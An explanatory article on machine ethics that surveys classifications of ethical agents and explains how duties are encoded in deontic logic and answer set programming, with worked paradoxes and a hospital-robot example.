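# Programming levels of ethical behaviour into artificial agents with computational logic and control theory

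## What does it mean for a program to behave ethically, and to what degree?

Machine ethics, a field shared by computer science and moral philosophy, studies how to build software and robots whose conduct meets moral standards. Its publications range from essays on what machines ought to do to working prototypes. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) found 49 papers that described a total of 48 machines in enough detail to implement them.

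In a typical problem, a nurse tells a care robot to fetch medicine that the patient has already refused. The robot could bring the tablet anyway, try to persuade her, leave her alone, or go back and tell the nurse. Susan Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, programmed a small humanoid robot called Nao for almost exactly this situation. AZoRobotics reported that the robot balances the risk of a missed dose against respect for the patient's autonomy, and backs off where the risk is low, as with a painkiller. In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues (2023) found that people prefer robots that can disobey an order for the sake of a principle such as personal autonomy. The finding held when the researchers varied how competent the robot seemed and how the case turned out.

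The care robot is an agent in the engineer's sense, meaning a program or robot that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. What it should do depends on norms, rules that make an action obligatory, permitted or forbidden under stated conditions. Moral philosophers justify norms in three main ways. Consequentialists look at outcomes, so they would compare the harm of a missed dose with the distress of being pressed to take it. Deontologists look at duties and rights, and many would treat the patient's refusal as binding even if the tablet would do her good. Virtue ethicists look at character and would want the robot to do what a kind and honest carer does.

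Deontology, consequentialism and virtue ethics are all hard to program. Rules conflict or turn out too coarse, there is no agreed way to measure well-being, and it is unclear what it would mean for a machine to have a character. According to Tolmeijer and colleagues, this last problem is why virtue ethics has been adopted least, though *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025) proposes a framework based on it. The three approaches often reach the same verdict for different reasons. If a woman on the subway steps in to protect an elderly man from a group of teenagers, consequentialism approves because she reduced suffering, deontology because she did her duty to help, and virtue ethics because she showed courage.

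### Deriving a verdict and steering towards a goal

Engineers have two main ways of turning norms into behaviour. One is logic, in which a programmer writes the norms and the facts as formulas and the computer derives what follows from them. The care robot's rules might say that it must not give a drug that a competent patient refuses, and that it must tell the nurse if missing the drug is dangerous. Given the facts about the patient and the drug, the computer reaches a verdict that anyone can trace back to the rules. The weak point is the facts, because someone or something has to establish that the patient is competent and that the missed dose is dangerous. Dennis and Slavkovik, in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* (2018), point out that most work in the field assumes, usually implicitly, that the ethical reasoner already has such nuanced information.

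Control theory is the engineering discipline of keeping a system close to a goal by repeatedly measuring and acting, as a thermostat does. A controller for the care robot would use a cost function, a formula that gives each course of action a number, and choose the action with the lowest one. The formula would have one term for the missed dose and another for the patient's distress. The controller would also have limits it could not break however much doing so lowered the cost, such as a ban on physical force. If the patient grows upset while the robot is talking to her, the controller raises the cost of persuasion after its next measurement and switches to something else.

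To choose this way, a program must predict what each action will lead to, which requires a model. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) proves that, under very broad conditions, any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must share the structure of the system it regulates. A robot that uses a patient's distress to guide its actions needs some model of the patient, and it will choose badly if that model is bad.

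### Four things that "level" can mean

People who write about levels or degrees of ethical behaviour in machines mean at least four different things.

- How much of the moral judgement the agent does itself. A pill dispenser with a timed lock does none of it. The Andersons' robot does some.
- How good or bad an act is. Some programs return only "acceptable" or "not acceptable", and others answer on a scale that runs from very ethical to very unethical. A fine enough scale also needs room for acts that are admirable without being required.
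- How high a rule ranks. ETHAN, an experimental system for emergencies that Dennis and Slavkovik describe, prefers a plan that breaks a minor rule to a plan that breaks a major one.
- How badly a rule is broken. A tablet that arrives ten minutes late and a tablet that arrives a day late both break the same schedule.

These vary independently. The timed lock exercises no judgement, yet the rule it enforces may be the most important one on the ward. A robot that deliberates at length can still do something terrible. A slight breach of a high-ranking rule may matter less than a gross breach of a low-ranking one, and knowing the robot's powers of judgement doesn't settle which is worse.

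### How much of the judgement the agent does itself

*Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), by the philosopher James Moor, gives the best-known classification. It starts with ethical-impact agents, whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. A digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. So do the robotic camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduce the exploitation of children as riders. The impact can go from good to harmful without anyone changing the machine. Moor imagines a program that compares dates by their last two digits and does good until the year 2000 and harm afterwards.

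Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. Moor's examples are aircraft devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground, and cash machines that check the customer's balance and limit daily withdrawals. A machine can also be implicitly unethical, such as a home computer infected with a virus that makes it send spam.

Explicit ethical agents identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations, and resolve conflicts between principles reasonably. Moor says they act "from" ethics, whereas the cash machine only acts according to it. His examples are fictional, chiefly Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act. These robots also show the danger of taking such laws literally. The First Law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, so a household robot might have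 to leave the house and roam the world preventing accidents.

Full ethical agents make ethical judgements as explicit agents do, but also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something). Normal adult humans are the standard example. Moor thought engineers should aim for explicit agents, because full ones might never exist and implicit ones are too modest a goal. Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses the value of Moor's scheme to regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

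The distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents is less sharp than the labels suggest. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, conceded that in some cases the difference may be "only a matter of degree". A dispenser with one built-in rule is plainly implicit. One with five hundred rules, with exceptions and a procedure for resolving conflicts, looks explicit, but nobody could say which added rule made it so.

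In *Moral Machines* (2008), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen treat ethical behaviour as a continuum. Yale Scientific describes two dimensions in Wallach's version: autonomy, or what the technology has the power to do, and ethical sensitivity, or what inputs it can use in deciding. A hammer has neither, but a thermostat is sensitive to temperature and can turn on a furnace. Within this continuum, Wallach and Allen distinguish operational morality, where the designers have settled the moral significance of everything the agent does, from functional morality, where the agent makes moral judgements without direct human instruction. Dennis and Slavkovik match operational morality to Moor's implicit agents and functional morality to his explicit ones.

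Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) sought a sharper distinction than Moor's in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*. Moor's test requires looking inside the machine, and they objected that many machines are too opaque for this. They also take "ethical" to refer to a concrete set of expectations about the machine, without committing to any moral theory. In their definition, an agent meets an expectation implicitly if it cannot violate it. An agent is explicitly ethical in a given situation if some theory of ethical action partially predicts its behaviour, and does so better than any rival theory, but nobody can guarantee that it will always choose an ethical action.

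Their example is a robotic floor cleaner in a house with a toddler and a staircase. Suppose the manufacturer can enumerate the environment and prove that the cleaner will never push the child down the stairs. The cleaner is then an implicit ethical agent, and a push would be a product defect, as when a toaster electrocutes its owner. In an open environment, the manufacturer can show only that the cleaner generally avoids such harm. The cleaner is then an explicit ethical agent, and a push would be a wrong choice that needs an excuse. Ordinary product liability covers the defect, but the wrong choice calls for something closer to a standard of due care.

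The formal version takes the set A of actions open to a machine at one moment. Gβ contains the actions that people's expectations permit, Gα the actions that the machine treats as permitted, and C the actions that would be evidence of a malfunction. No permitted action may count as a malfunction, so C and Gβ never overlap. The machine is implicitly ethical if three things hold:

- everything in Gα is also in Gβ;
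- every action outside Gα is in C;
- all the actions in Gα are ethically equivalent.

A machine is explicitly ethical if it groups actions by their ethical status and if at least one action available to it is wrong without being a malfunction. For a care robot, such an action might be hiding a tablet in the patient's soup. An explicitly ethical robot could do this without malfunctioning, although it should not. Every wrong action by an implicitly ethical machine is a malfunction, so no machine can be both explicitly and implicitly ethical.

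The conditions for implicit agency are stricter than they look because together they require Gα and Gβ to coincide, so every action people permit must be ethically as good as every other. Suppose the robot may either leave quietly or leave and inform the nurse, and informing the nurse is better. The robot is then not an implicit agent, but that alone does not make it an explicit one. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues call the classification preliminary.

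The choice of test affects how a system is classified, as two 2018 papers that share an author, Marija Slavkovik, show. Dennis and Slavkovik count Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, a module that vetoes a weapon system's proposed use of lethal force if it would break the laws of war, as explicitly ethical, while Dyrkolbotn and colleagues give it as an example of an implicit agent. The two papers differ in the same way on ETHAN. Both classifications are defensible. The governor reasons with the prohibitions and obligations it contains, so Moor would have grounds to call it explicit, but it only removes options, which makes it implicit on the observer's test. Under that test, an explicit agent stops counting as explicit once someone proves that it will behave ethically. This is awkward for engineers, so Moor's criterion is more useful to anyone writing the program.

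The observers have the stronger argument about evidence, though. Moor would judge a robot's competence mainly by the justifications it gives, because humans disagree so much about verdicts. But different theories often recommend the same act, as in the subway case, and a machine could produce persuasive reasons unrelated to what caused its behaviour.

Cybernetics, the study of regulation and feedback in machines, organisms and organisations, offers a different set of levels. *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* (2020), by Mick Ashby, lists nine properties that a regulator needs. Purpose, truth, variety of possible actions, predictability, intelligence and influence make it effective. To be ethical, it also needs rules in an unambiguous order of priority, integrity (chiefly resistance to tampering) and transparency. The rules block some of the available actions, so an ethical regulator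 has fewer options than an unscrupulous rival. In an earlier conference version of the paper, Ashby sorts systems into six levels: simple, complex, ethical, superintelligent, superintelligent and ethical, and superintelligent and unethical.

The highest level is the worst one, so this is not a scale of ethical behaviour. Ethics is included only as a pass or a fail on the nine properties. The supporting proof is also weak, because the claim that nine are enough rests on Ashby's not having met a counterexample. Ashby also promises to add a tenth property if anybody finds one, so no evidence could refute the claim.

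### Who should do the judging

*Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* also argues for keeping moral judgement out of the machine. It holds that lawmakers face the ethical dilemmas, and a law-abiding citizen or robot only has to follow the laws they make. If a legislature decides that a runaway train should take the track with the fewest people on it, a program can follow that decision as a simple rule. The paper accepts that such a machine might blindly obey an evil law, and leaves that problem to politics.

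Dennis and Slavkovik make a more modest argument for the same conclusion. Implicit agents are clearly better where possible, because developers can evaluate the moral choices while they build the machine and can give assurances about what it will do. This worked for decades because industrial robots, which could kill, operated in segregated spaces that only trained staff entered, and the developers of other AI systems knew the one task each would perform.

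Problems arise in unpredictable settings, and customers now deploy off-the-shelf software for tasks and in places that its developers never considered. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues add that the most important norms are too vague and context-dependent to be much use to an agent that cannot interpret them. A self-driving car may have to break a traffic rule to avoid a serious accident. Even "respect the patient's refusal" needs interpretation, since the patient may be confused, joking, or refusing the painkiller but not the heart drug. Ashby's runaway train is an easy case for legislators because philosophers have already reduced it to a choice between two tracks with a number of deaths on each. The case for explicit agents is stronger on hospital wards, where decisions have not been simplified in this way.

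Moor, writing in 2009, thought the most serious objection to robot ethics was that computers lack common sense and do badly in open environments, where implicit ethical agents are also inadequate. He was content with machines that do well enough in a limited domain, such as distributing aid after a hurricane. ETHAN's designers assume that normal operation is ethical by design and use explicit reasoning only in exceptional circumstances. A care robot could likewise have fixed limits on dose and force, and reason explicitly only when a patient refuses treatment. Even a competent robot should not make every decision. In Moor's example, a robot is perfectly able to choose a woman's next meal, but she would justifiably rather choose it herself.

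Some philosophers deny that any of these machines is an agent. Kenneth Himma's definitions, as reported by Tolmeijer and colleagues, require an agent to have intentional mental states, and a moral agent also to choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand moral rules. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues against Moor that the "weaker" ethical agents are not agents. Moor responds to doubts about consciousness and free will by arguing that a chess program has neither and still plays good chess. That reply does little to settle whether a machine can be blamed, but the question of how it should behave can be addressed separately. Even a sceptic who regards the care robot as an appliance has to specify what it does when the patient says no.

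## How is a duty written in logic, and why does the simplest logic fail?

To make a care robot respect a patient's refusal, a programmer has to write that duty in a notation a computer can reason with. One such notation is deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Ernst Mally published an early system in 1926, but "ought to be" turned out to be equivalent to "is" in it, so it was useless for describing wrongdoing. Georg Henrik von Wright revived the project in 1951, and standard deontic logic grew out of his work. Standard deontic logic is the most cited and studied system in the field, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic*.

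### One operator and a set of ideal worlds

Standard deontic logic starts from ordinary propositional logic, which joins sentences with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). It adds an operator O, where Op means that p is obligatory. Permission and prohibition are abbreviations:

- Pp, "p is permitted", stands for ¬O¬p. There is no duty to bring about the opposite of p.
- Fp, "p is forbidden", stands for O¬p. There is a duty to bring about the opposite of p.

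If r means "the robot gives the refused tablet", then Fr, O¬r and ¬Pr are three ways of writing the same norm. An act is optional if neither it nor its opposite is obligatory.

Three principles govern O:

- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If a conditional is obligatory and its "if" part is obligatory, so is its "then" part.
- D: Op → ¬O¬p. Nobody has a duty to do something and also a duty not to do it.
- Necessitation: if logic alone proves p, then Op. This is odd as ethics, but logicians keep it mostly for convenience.

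K and necessitation together yield a further rule, here called inheritance: if q follows logically from p, then Oq follows from Op. Since p → q is provable, necessitation gives O(p → q), and K then lets us derive Oq from Op. Inheritance causes much of the trouble described below, though it seems harmless.

The axioms can be understood in terms of possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way things might be. A world counts as ideal relative to a given world if everything obligatory in the given world happens there. Op is true if p holds in all the ideal worlds, Pp if it holds in at least one, and Fp if it holds in none. Axiom D then requires that there is always at least one ideal world.

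The actual world need not be ideal, so Op does not imply p. This is right, because people break their duties. But nobody in an ideal world has broken a duty, so ideal worlds are a poor guide to what to do after somebody breaks one.

### Posting a letter or burning it

The Danish philosopher Alf Ross found a puzzle that arises from a single duty. Let m mean "you post the letter" and b mean "you burn the letter".

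1. Om. You ought to post the letter.
2. m → (m ∨ b). This is a truth of logic.
3. O(m ∨ b), from 1 and 2 by inheritance. You ought to post the letter or burn it.

Burning the letter satisfies line 3. Nothing here is contradictory, and anyone who burns the letter still breaks the duty in line 1, so some philosophers would not be troubled, but an engineer has more reason to worry. If one part of a program derives duties and another looks for the easiest way to fulfil each of them, the program may burn the letter to satisfy line 3. The Good Samaritan paradox has the same source. You ought to nurse the victim of a robbery, and nursing such a victim implies that a robbery took place, so it follows that a robbery ought to have taken place.

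### Jones and his neighbours

Roderick Chisholm's 1963 puzzle produces a contradiction. Let g mean "Jones goes to help his neighbours" and let t mean "Jones tells them he is coming".

1. Og. Jones ought to go.
2. O(g → t). It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. ¬g → O¬t. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. ¬g. He doesn't go.

All four could easily be true of a real person. The contradiction takes four more lines:

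5. Og → Ot, from 2 by K.
6. Ot, from 1 and 5.
7. O¬t, from 3 and 4.
8. ¬O¬t, from 6 by D, which contradicts 7.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* traces the clash to two ways of deriving a duty from a conditional. Line 6 combines the conditional with another duty (deontic detachment), and line 7 combines it with a fact (factual detachment). Standard deontic logic uses the same operator for Jones's duty to tell, which belongs to a world where he goes, and his duty to keep quiet, which belongs to the world where he stayed at home.

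Sentences 2 and 3 put the O in different places. Writing them alike removes the contradiction, but then one of the four sentences follows from another, which is not the case in English. If sentence 2 becomes g → Ot, it follows from sentence 4, because a conditional with a false "if" part is automatically true. If sentence 3 becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from sentence 1 by inheritance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* presents the problem as this choice between inconsistency and lost independence. Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, used a theorem prover to check a version about a thief who ought not to steal but, having stolen, ought to be punished. The prover found the mixed version inconsistent in 0.03 seconds, not counting the translation, which took longer. Each uniform version contained a redundant sentence.

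Sentence 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only when another obligation has been broken. Such duties are common, and include apologies, compensation, fines, and the care robot's duty to call a nurse after it has given the wrong dose. Some logicians try to resolve the clash by saying that Jones's duty to go lapses when it is too late to set off. That works for Jones, but *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) repeats a version in which the order of events plays no part. In this version, there ought to be no dog; if there is no dog, there ought to be no warning sign; if there is a dog, there ought to be a warning sign; and there is a dog.

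### Killing gently

James Forrester's 1984 paradox is worse because its conclusion is a duty to commit the crime. Let k mean "Smith kills Jones" and g mean "Smith kills Jones gently".

1. O¬k. Smith ought not to kill Jones.
2. k → Og. If Smith kills Jones, he ought to do it gently.
3. k. Smith kills Jones.
4. Og, from 2 and 3.
5. g → k. Nobody can kill gently without killing.
6. Ok, from 4 and 5 by inheritance. Smith ought to kill Jones.
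7. ¬O¬k, from 6 by D, which contradicts 1.

Hector-Neri Castañeda called this the deepest paradox of deontic logic. Joaquin (2023), in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, replies that it is ill-formulated. He may be right about the English wording, but a standard prover given these formulas still derives the contradiction.

### How one conflict makes everything derivable

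Duties also conflict when nobody has done wrong. In a puzzle named after Plato, a mother has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but her child suddenly needs to go to hospital. She can't do both, so the duty to take the child implies a duty not to have dinner. Let d mean "she has dinner with the friend", and let q be any sentence.

1. Od.
2. O¬d.
3. O(d ∧ ¬d), because standard deontic logic lets two duties combine into one.
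4. (d ∧ ¬d) → q, because in classical logic a contradiction implies anything.
5. Oq, by inheritance.

Since q can be any sentence, the same proof can give the mother any duty, such as a duty to burn down the restaurant. Logicians call this deontic explosion. With axiom D, line 1 also gives ¬O¬d, which contradicts line 2, so every sentence of the language follows, whether or not it mentions a duty.

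Van der Torre and Tan discuss a derivation showing that the explosion still occurs if we drop D and forbid combining contradictory duties. From Op, inheritance gives O(f ∨ p) for any f. The duties O(f ∨ p) and O¬p do not contradict each other, so they combine into O(f ∧ ¬p), and inheritance then gives Of. Van der Torre and Tan block this by allowing duties to be combined only in a first phase and weakened only in a second. But the order of steps in a proof now matters, and Ross's paradox about the letter still arises in the second phase.

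Researchers are still working on deontic explosion. *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026) builds on a logic that José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed in 1997. In 2017, Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen reported that some of the logic's conditions conflict with each other, and Carmo and Jones published a revision in 2022.

### Ranking the worlds

One family of repairs ranks worlds from better to worse instead of dividing them into ideal and non-ideal. Obligations can then be conditional. O(q/p) means "q is obligatory given p", and it is true if q holds in the best of the worlds where p holds. Without a condition, q is obligatory if it holds in the best of all the worlds.

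Chisholm's story fits this easily if the worlds where Jones goes and tells rank highest, those where he stays at home and keeps quiet come next, and all others rank below. He goes in the best worlds, tells in the best worlds where he goes, and keeps quiet in the best worlds where he stays at home. All three duties therefore hold, even though he in fact stays at home. Forrester's case also becomes harmless. In the best worlds where Smith kills, he kills gently, and the only "duty to kill" left is the trivial duty to kill given that he kills.

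The ranking approach gives up factual detachment. O(¬t/¬g) and ¬g do not yield a plain O¬t, because if they did the clash would return. Someone therefore has to decide which facts the robot should take as fixed before it looks for the best remaining world. If the robot takes too much as fixed, it stops trying to prevent avoidable harm. Won argues in *Chisholm's Paradox Revisited* that the ranking approach, which many people think has escaped Chisholm's paradox, faces a new trilemma about contrary-to-duty obligations. Ross's paradox also remains, since every world where you post the letter is a world where you post it or burn it. Plato's dilemma remains too, because the best worlds cannot both include the dinner and lack it.

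### Treating norms as rules with inputs

Under ranking, an obligation is still something that can be true or false. The command "Shut the door" is neither, yet people seem to infer commands from other commands. Philosophers call this difficulty Jørgensen's dilemma. Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, avoids it by writing each norm as a pair of a condition and a duty. The logic takes facts as input and gives duties as output.

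Chisholm's norms become (always, go), (go, tell) and (not go, not tell). If the input is "Jones doesn't go" and output duties can be reused as inputs, the output contains "go", "tell" and "not tell". The repair is to keep only the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with both itself and the input. This removes (always, go) and leaves "not tell" as the output. The same repair removes Forrester's contradiction. It also puts conflicting norms in separate sets, so they cannot combine into a contradiction that implies every duty.

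This filtering, however, removes the duty Jones broke from the output, so a program meant to blame him must also check the unfiltered norms. If several sets are equally large, a person must also decide whether the robot should follow only what all of them require or choose one. In the usual versions, whatever follows from an output is also an output, so Ross's paradox remains. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) handles Chisholm and gentle murder in a similar way, by requiring duties derived from the rules to be consistent with the facts.

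### Whose duty is it?

Standard deontic logic doesn't represent agents, so "it ought to be that the patient gets her medicine" leaves open whether the duty falls on the robot, the nurse or the pharmacy. Logics of agency add an operator for "agent α sees to it that p". John Horty used one to distinguish "it ought to be that α sees to it that p" from "α ought to see to it that p".

Horty pictures time as a tree. At each moment an agent has several choices, each choice leaves open several complete histories, and each history has a value. One choice beats another if even its worst history is at least as good as the other's best, and the reverse is not true. An agent ought to see to it that p is true if every unbeaten choice guarantees p.

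Suppose an agent can keep €5 or stake it on a fair coin that will pay €10 or nothing. In the best history the agent gambles and wins, so in one sense it ought to be that the agent gambles. But gambling might leave the agent with nothing, so neither choice beats the other and the agent has no duty to gamble.

Horty's definition repairs a failure that the puzzles of Ross, Chisholm and Forrester do not test for, and it leaves the problems they do raise largely unsolved. It also creates a new problem because it ignores what the agent knows. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) sets out three of Horty's puzzles. In one, a coin already lies on the table under somebody's hand. A correct bet wins €10, a wrong one wins nothing and not betting wins €5. The best choice is to bet on whichever side is showing, so under the definition the agent ought to bet either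 way. The agent knows this, but does not know which bet to place. If not betting also pays €10, not betting is plainly the sensible choice, but under the definition the agent does not know that it ought to refrain.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen add a subjective "ought". A choice is subjectively better only if its outcome is at least as good in every situation the agent can't distinguish from the real one. Under this definition, the agent no longer has a subjective duty to gamble in the €5 version, and gains a duty to refrain in the €10 version. The logic also excuses a doctor who fails to stop the bleeding because she doesn't know how. However, it requires more operators and strong assumptions about knowledge, including that agents know nothing about the present beyond what they themselves are doing.

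### Two robots in intensive care

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, proposed that robots perform only those actions that "can be proved ethically permissible in a human-selected deontic logic". Human overseers choose the ethical code and may mix theories, for example a utilitarian rule for doses of painkiller and a duty-based one for mercy killing. Programmers then formalise the code, together with general truths about time and action and local facts such as the hospital's floor plan. If the prover cannot settle a case, the robot stops and people take over. Bringsjord and colleagues favour proofs over tests because success in past trials does not guarantee success in the next one.

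Their example uses Horty's logic in a version that Yuko Murakami axiomatised. It takes place in a hospital in 2020, then fourteen years away. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support who should recover. Robot R2 looks after a patient in fair condition but extreme pain, whose medication is very expensive. R1 could end its patient's life support without authorisation, to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists. R2 could delay the pain medication to save money. There are four candidate codes (here the letter O names a code, not the operator):

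- J: R1 ought to see to it that life support ends.
- J*: J holds, and R2 ought to see to it that the medication is late.
- O: R2 ought to see to it that the medication is not late.
- O*: O holds, and R1 ought to see to it that life support does not end.

Bringsjord and colleagues grade the four possible outcomes with symbols, since numbers might suggest that they had already accepted utilitarianism.

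| R1 | R2 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| continues life support | gives medication on time | +!! |
| continues life support | delays medication | − |
| ends life support | gives medication on time | −! |
| ends life support | delays medication | −!! |

They also assume that the robots meet all "stringent" obligations, meaning that if a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to something, it does so. The prover then looks for a proof of +!! under each code in turn. It finds one for O* but not for J, J* or O.

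The three negative answers do not all mean the same thing. Under J and J*, R1 ends a life, which makes the best outcome impossible. Under O, R2 behaves well but nothing constrains R1, so the best outcome is possible but unproven, and a safety engineer is still right to reject O.

The positive answer means that if O* is in force and the robots do what they stringently ought to do, both patients get proper care. With two actions and four outcomes, anyone can see this without a computer. The codes contain only ordinary obligations, and Bringsjord and colleagues rely on a human using an interactive reasoning system to get from these to stringent ones. So the example shows that the method can be run, but its real benefit would come with codes too large for a person to check. Even then, the overseers need a consistent code, because in classical logic an inconsistent one makes every action provably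 permissible.

Bringsjord and colleagues admit a larger gap. Their method requires robots to take only permissible actions and perform the obligatory ones, but it does not specify what to do once someone has violated a duty. They retell Chisholm's story with Jones as a surgeon who fails to perform a lifesaving operation, and concede that any such system must handle this kind of case, because people will neglect their duties even if robots never do. For example, O* gives R2 no instructions if somebody has already switched off the other patient's life support. They were less worried about speed, because they expected no more than about four million formulas and thought that provers could already handle sets of that size quickly enough.

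Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015), in *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, tested the same hospital example with Hyper, a general-purpose theorem prover. They dropped the agency operators and wrote the codes in standard deontic logic, relying on a claim that the two logics do not differ essentially. They then translated the formulas into description logic, a language for classifying things by their properties and relations, and required the grading of outcomes to hold in every ideal world. To test O*, they assumed that it was in force and that some ideal world lacked the outcome +!!. Hyper found this impossible, so O* passed the test, and it was the only code that did. The run took 2.596 seconds, compared with 2.548 for Pellet, a reasoner built for description logic.

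Furbach and colleagues conclude that O* ensures the best outcome, but the formula they tested supports the weaker claim that if +!! holds in every ideal world, then +!! ought to happen. To derive what the robots do from this, Bringsjord's team needed the separate assumption about stringent obligations, which the translation for Hyper omits.

### Putting a price on broken duties

*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) drops most of the axioms and penalizes broken duties. It uses answer set programming (ASP), in which each solution to a program is a consistent set of conclusions supported by the program's rules. A weak constraint describes something a solution should avoid and gives it a weight and a level. The solver picks the solution whose violated constraints have the lowest total weight at the highest level, and uses lower levels only to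 break ties.

For every act, the program guesses whether it is obligatory, whether it is forbidden and whether the agent does it. Ordinary constraints throw out any solution in which an act is both obligatory and forbidden, or in which the agent omits an obligatory act or does a forbidden one. Weak constraints at level 1 charge one unit for every obligation and prohibition, so that the program does not invent duties. Real duties sit higher up. For Ross's letter, a constraint at level 2 charges one unit if posting is not obligatory. The possibilities then compare like this:

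- No duties: 1 at level 2, and 0 at level 1.
- A duty to post: 0 at level 2, and 1 at level 1.
- A duty to post and a duty to burn: 0 at level 2, and 2 at level 1.

The agent has a duty to post the letter and never acquires a duty to burn it. It could still burn the letter for no reason, unless the programmer adds a rule that a letter cannot be both burned and posted.

In Plato's dilemma, Hatschka and colleagues put the child at level 3 and the dinner at level 2 and state that the mother cannot do both. The only best solution is to help the child and give up the dinner, the lower-level duty. The program never holds both duties at once, so it avoids a contradiction from which every statement would follow. Weights can also let small duties add up, so that three duties of weight k balance one of weight 3k at the same level.

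Their most instructive test is about a holiday cottage. There must be no fence, but if there is one it must be white, and a cottage by the sea may have a fence. The duty to paint the fence white is a contrary-to-duty obligation, like the duty to kill gently, whereas the permission for seaside cottages is an exception to the ban. For a fenced cottage by the sea, the program correctly derives no duty to paint and applies no penalty. If the cottage is inland, the program requires white paint and also penalizes the fence.

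That penalty is the only record of the broken rule. No solution may contain a prohibition that the agent breaks, so the best solution for a fenced inland cottage does not list the fence as forbidden. Weights and levels also treat every pair of duties as comparable, although some pairs may not be. Hatschka and colleagues, who also tried their encoding as a filter on a program that plays Pac-Man, found that even simple norms can need many constraints. "See to it that the child stays dry" is especially awkward to encode, because the agent must do more than avoid wetting the child. It may have to keep her indoors when rain is coming.

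Gupta and colleagues object to this kind of encoding because it interprets the deontic operators indirectly instead of mapping them directly onto answer set programming. People handle Chisholm's story easily, they argue, so a formal solution should be simple too. They write each duty as an ordinary constraint that switches off under a stated condition. "Jones goes" is compulsory unless there is independent proof that he doesn't, in which case the only remaining solution is that he stays at home and keeps quiet. This shortens the code and removes the contradiction, but they use the same switch for the rule against eating with one's fingers, which lapses when the host serves asparagus. The program drops the rule in both cases, even though Jones has done something wrong and a guest who eats asparagus by hand has not. A care robot that has to report its own mistakes would need something more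 to distinguish the two cases.

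## How can a program handle exceptions and conflicting duties?

Most moral rules have exceptions that nobody lists in advance. Many people who think lying is wrong would still lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding, a case that Benjamin Constant raised against Immanuel Kant. Classical logic is poorly suited to such cases because it is monotonic, which means that adding statements never invalidates a conclusion that already followed. Once a program has proved that lying is forbidden, learning about the murderer cannot undo the proof. The programmer would have to write every exception into the rule, and the program would have to rule out each one before concluding that any particular lie is forbidden.

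A program that uses non-monotonic logic can withdraw a conclusion when it is given a new fact. Ganascia (2007), in *Modeling Ethical Rules of Lying with Answer Set Programming*, starts from the common view that ethical rules are defaults, which allow exceptions, and computes what follows from different ethical theories. According to Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, researchers have used the same technique to formalise Aristotle's rules, Kant's categorical imperative and Constant's objection to it.

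### Five lines about lying

Here is "do not lie, unless a life depends on it" as an answer set program. The sign ":-" means "if", a comma means "and", and a line without ":-" is a fact.

```
asked.
life_at_risk :- murderer_at_door.
forbidden(lie) :- asked, not life_at_risk.
permitted(lie) :- asked, not forbidden(lie).
tell_truth :- forbidden(lie).
```

This program has exactly one answer set, or set of conclusions that the rules support:

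- {asked, forbidden(lie), tell_truth}

Now add a sixth line, the fact "murderer_at_door.", and run the program again:

- {asked, murderer_at_door, life_at_risk, permitted(lie)}

The extra fact removes two conclusions, the ban on lying and the decision to tell the truth. The second answer set permits the lie without requiring it, so someone still has to write a rule for what the agent does next.

We can check the first answer set by hand. We first delete every rule with a "not" condition that the set contradicts. This removes the fourth line, which requires "not forbidden(lie)", because the set contains forbidden(lie). We then remove the other "not" conditions, which turns the third line into "lying is forbidden if someone asks". The rules that are left yield asked, forbidden(lie) and tell_truth. This is the set we started with, so it is an answer set.

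The word "not" here means that the program has failed to prove something, which is weaker than proving that it is false. In answer set programming, a minus sign marks what is provably false. A care robot with the rule "give penicillin if not allergic" will give penicillin to a patient whose record is blank. With the rule "give penicillin if -allergic", it will wait until it can prove that the patient has no allergy. In the program about lying, an agent that fails to recognise the murderer will tell him the truth. The programmer has to judge which mistake would be worse when choosing between the two negations.

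Conflicting duties need not produce a contradiction either. Take the mother torn between her dinner promise and her child's trip to hospital:

```
dinner :- not hospital.
hospital :- not dinner.
```

This program has two answer sets, {dinner} and {hospital}. Each is consistent, and neither implies that she should burn down the restaurant, whereas standard deontic logic did. But the program does not rank one above the other. If the programmer adds "not emergency" to the conditions for dinner and the fact "emergency." to the program, only the answer set containing hospital remains.

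### Deriving the verdict from what an act causes

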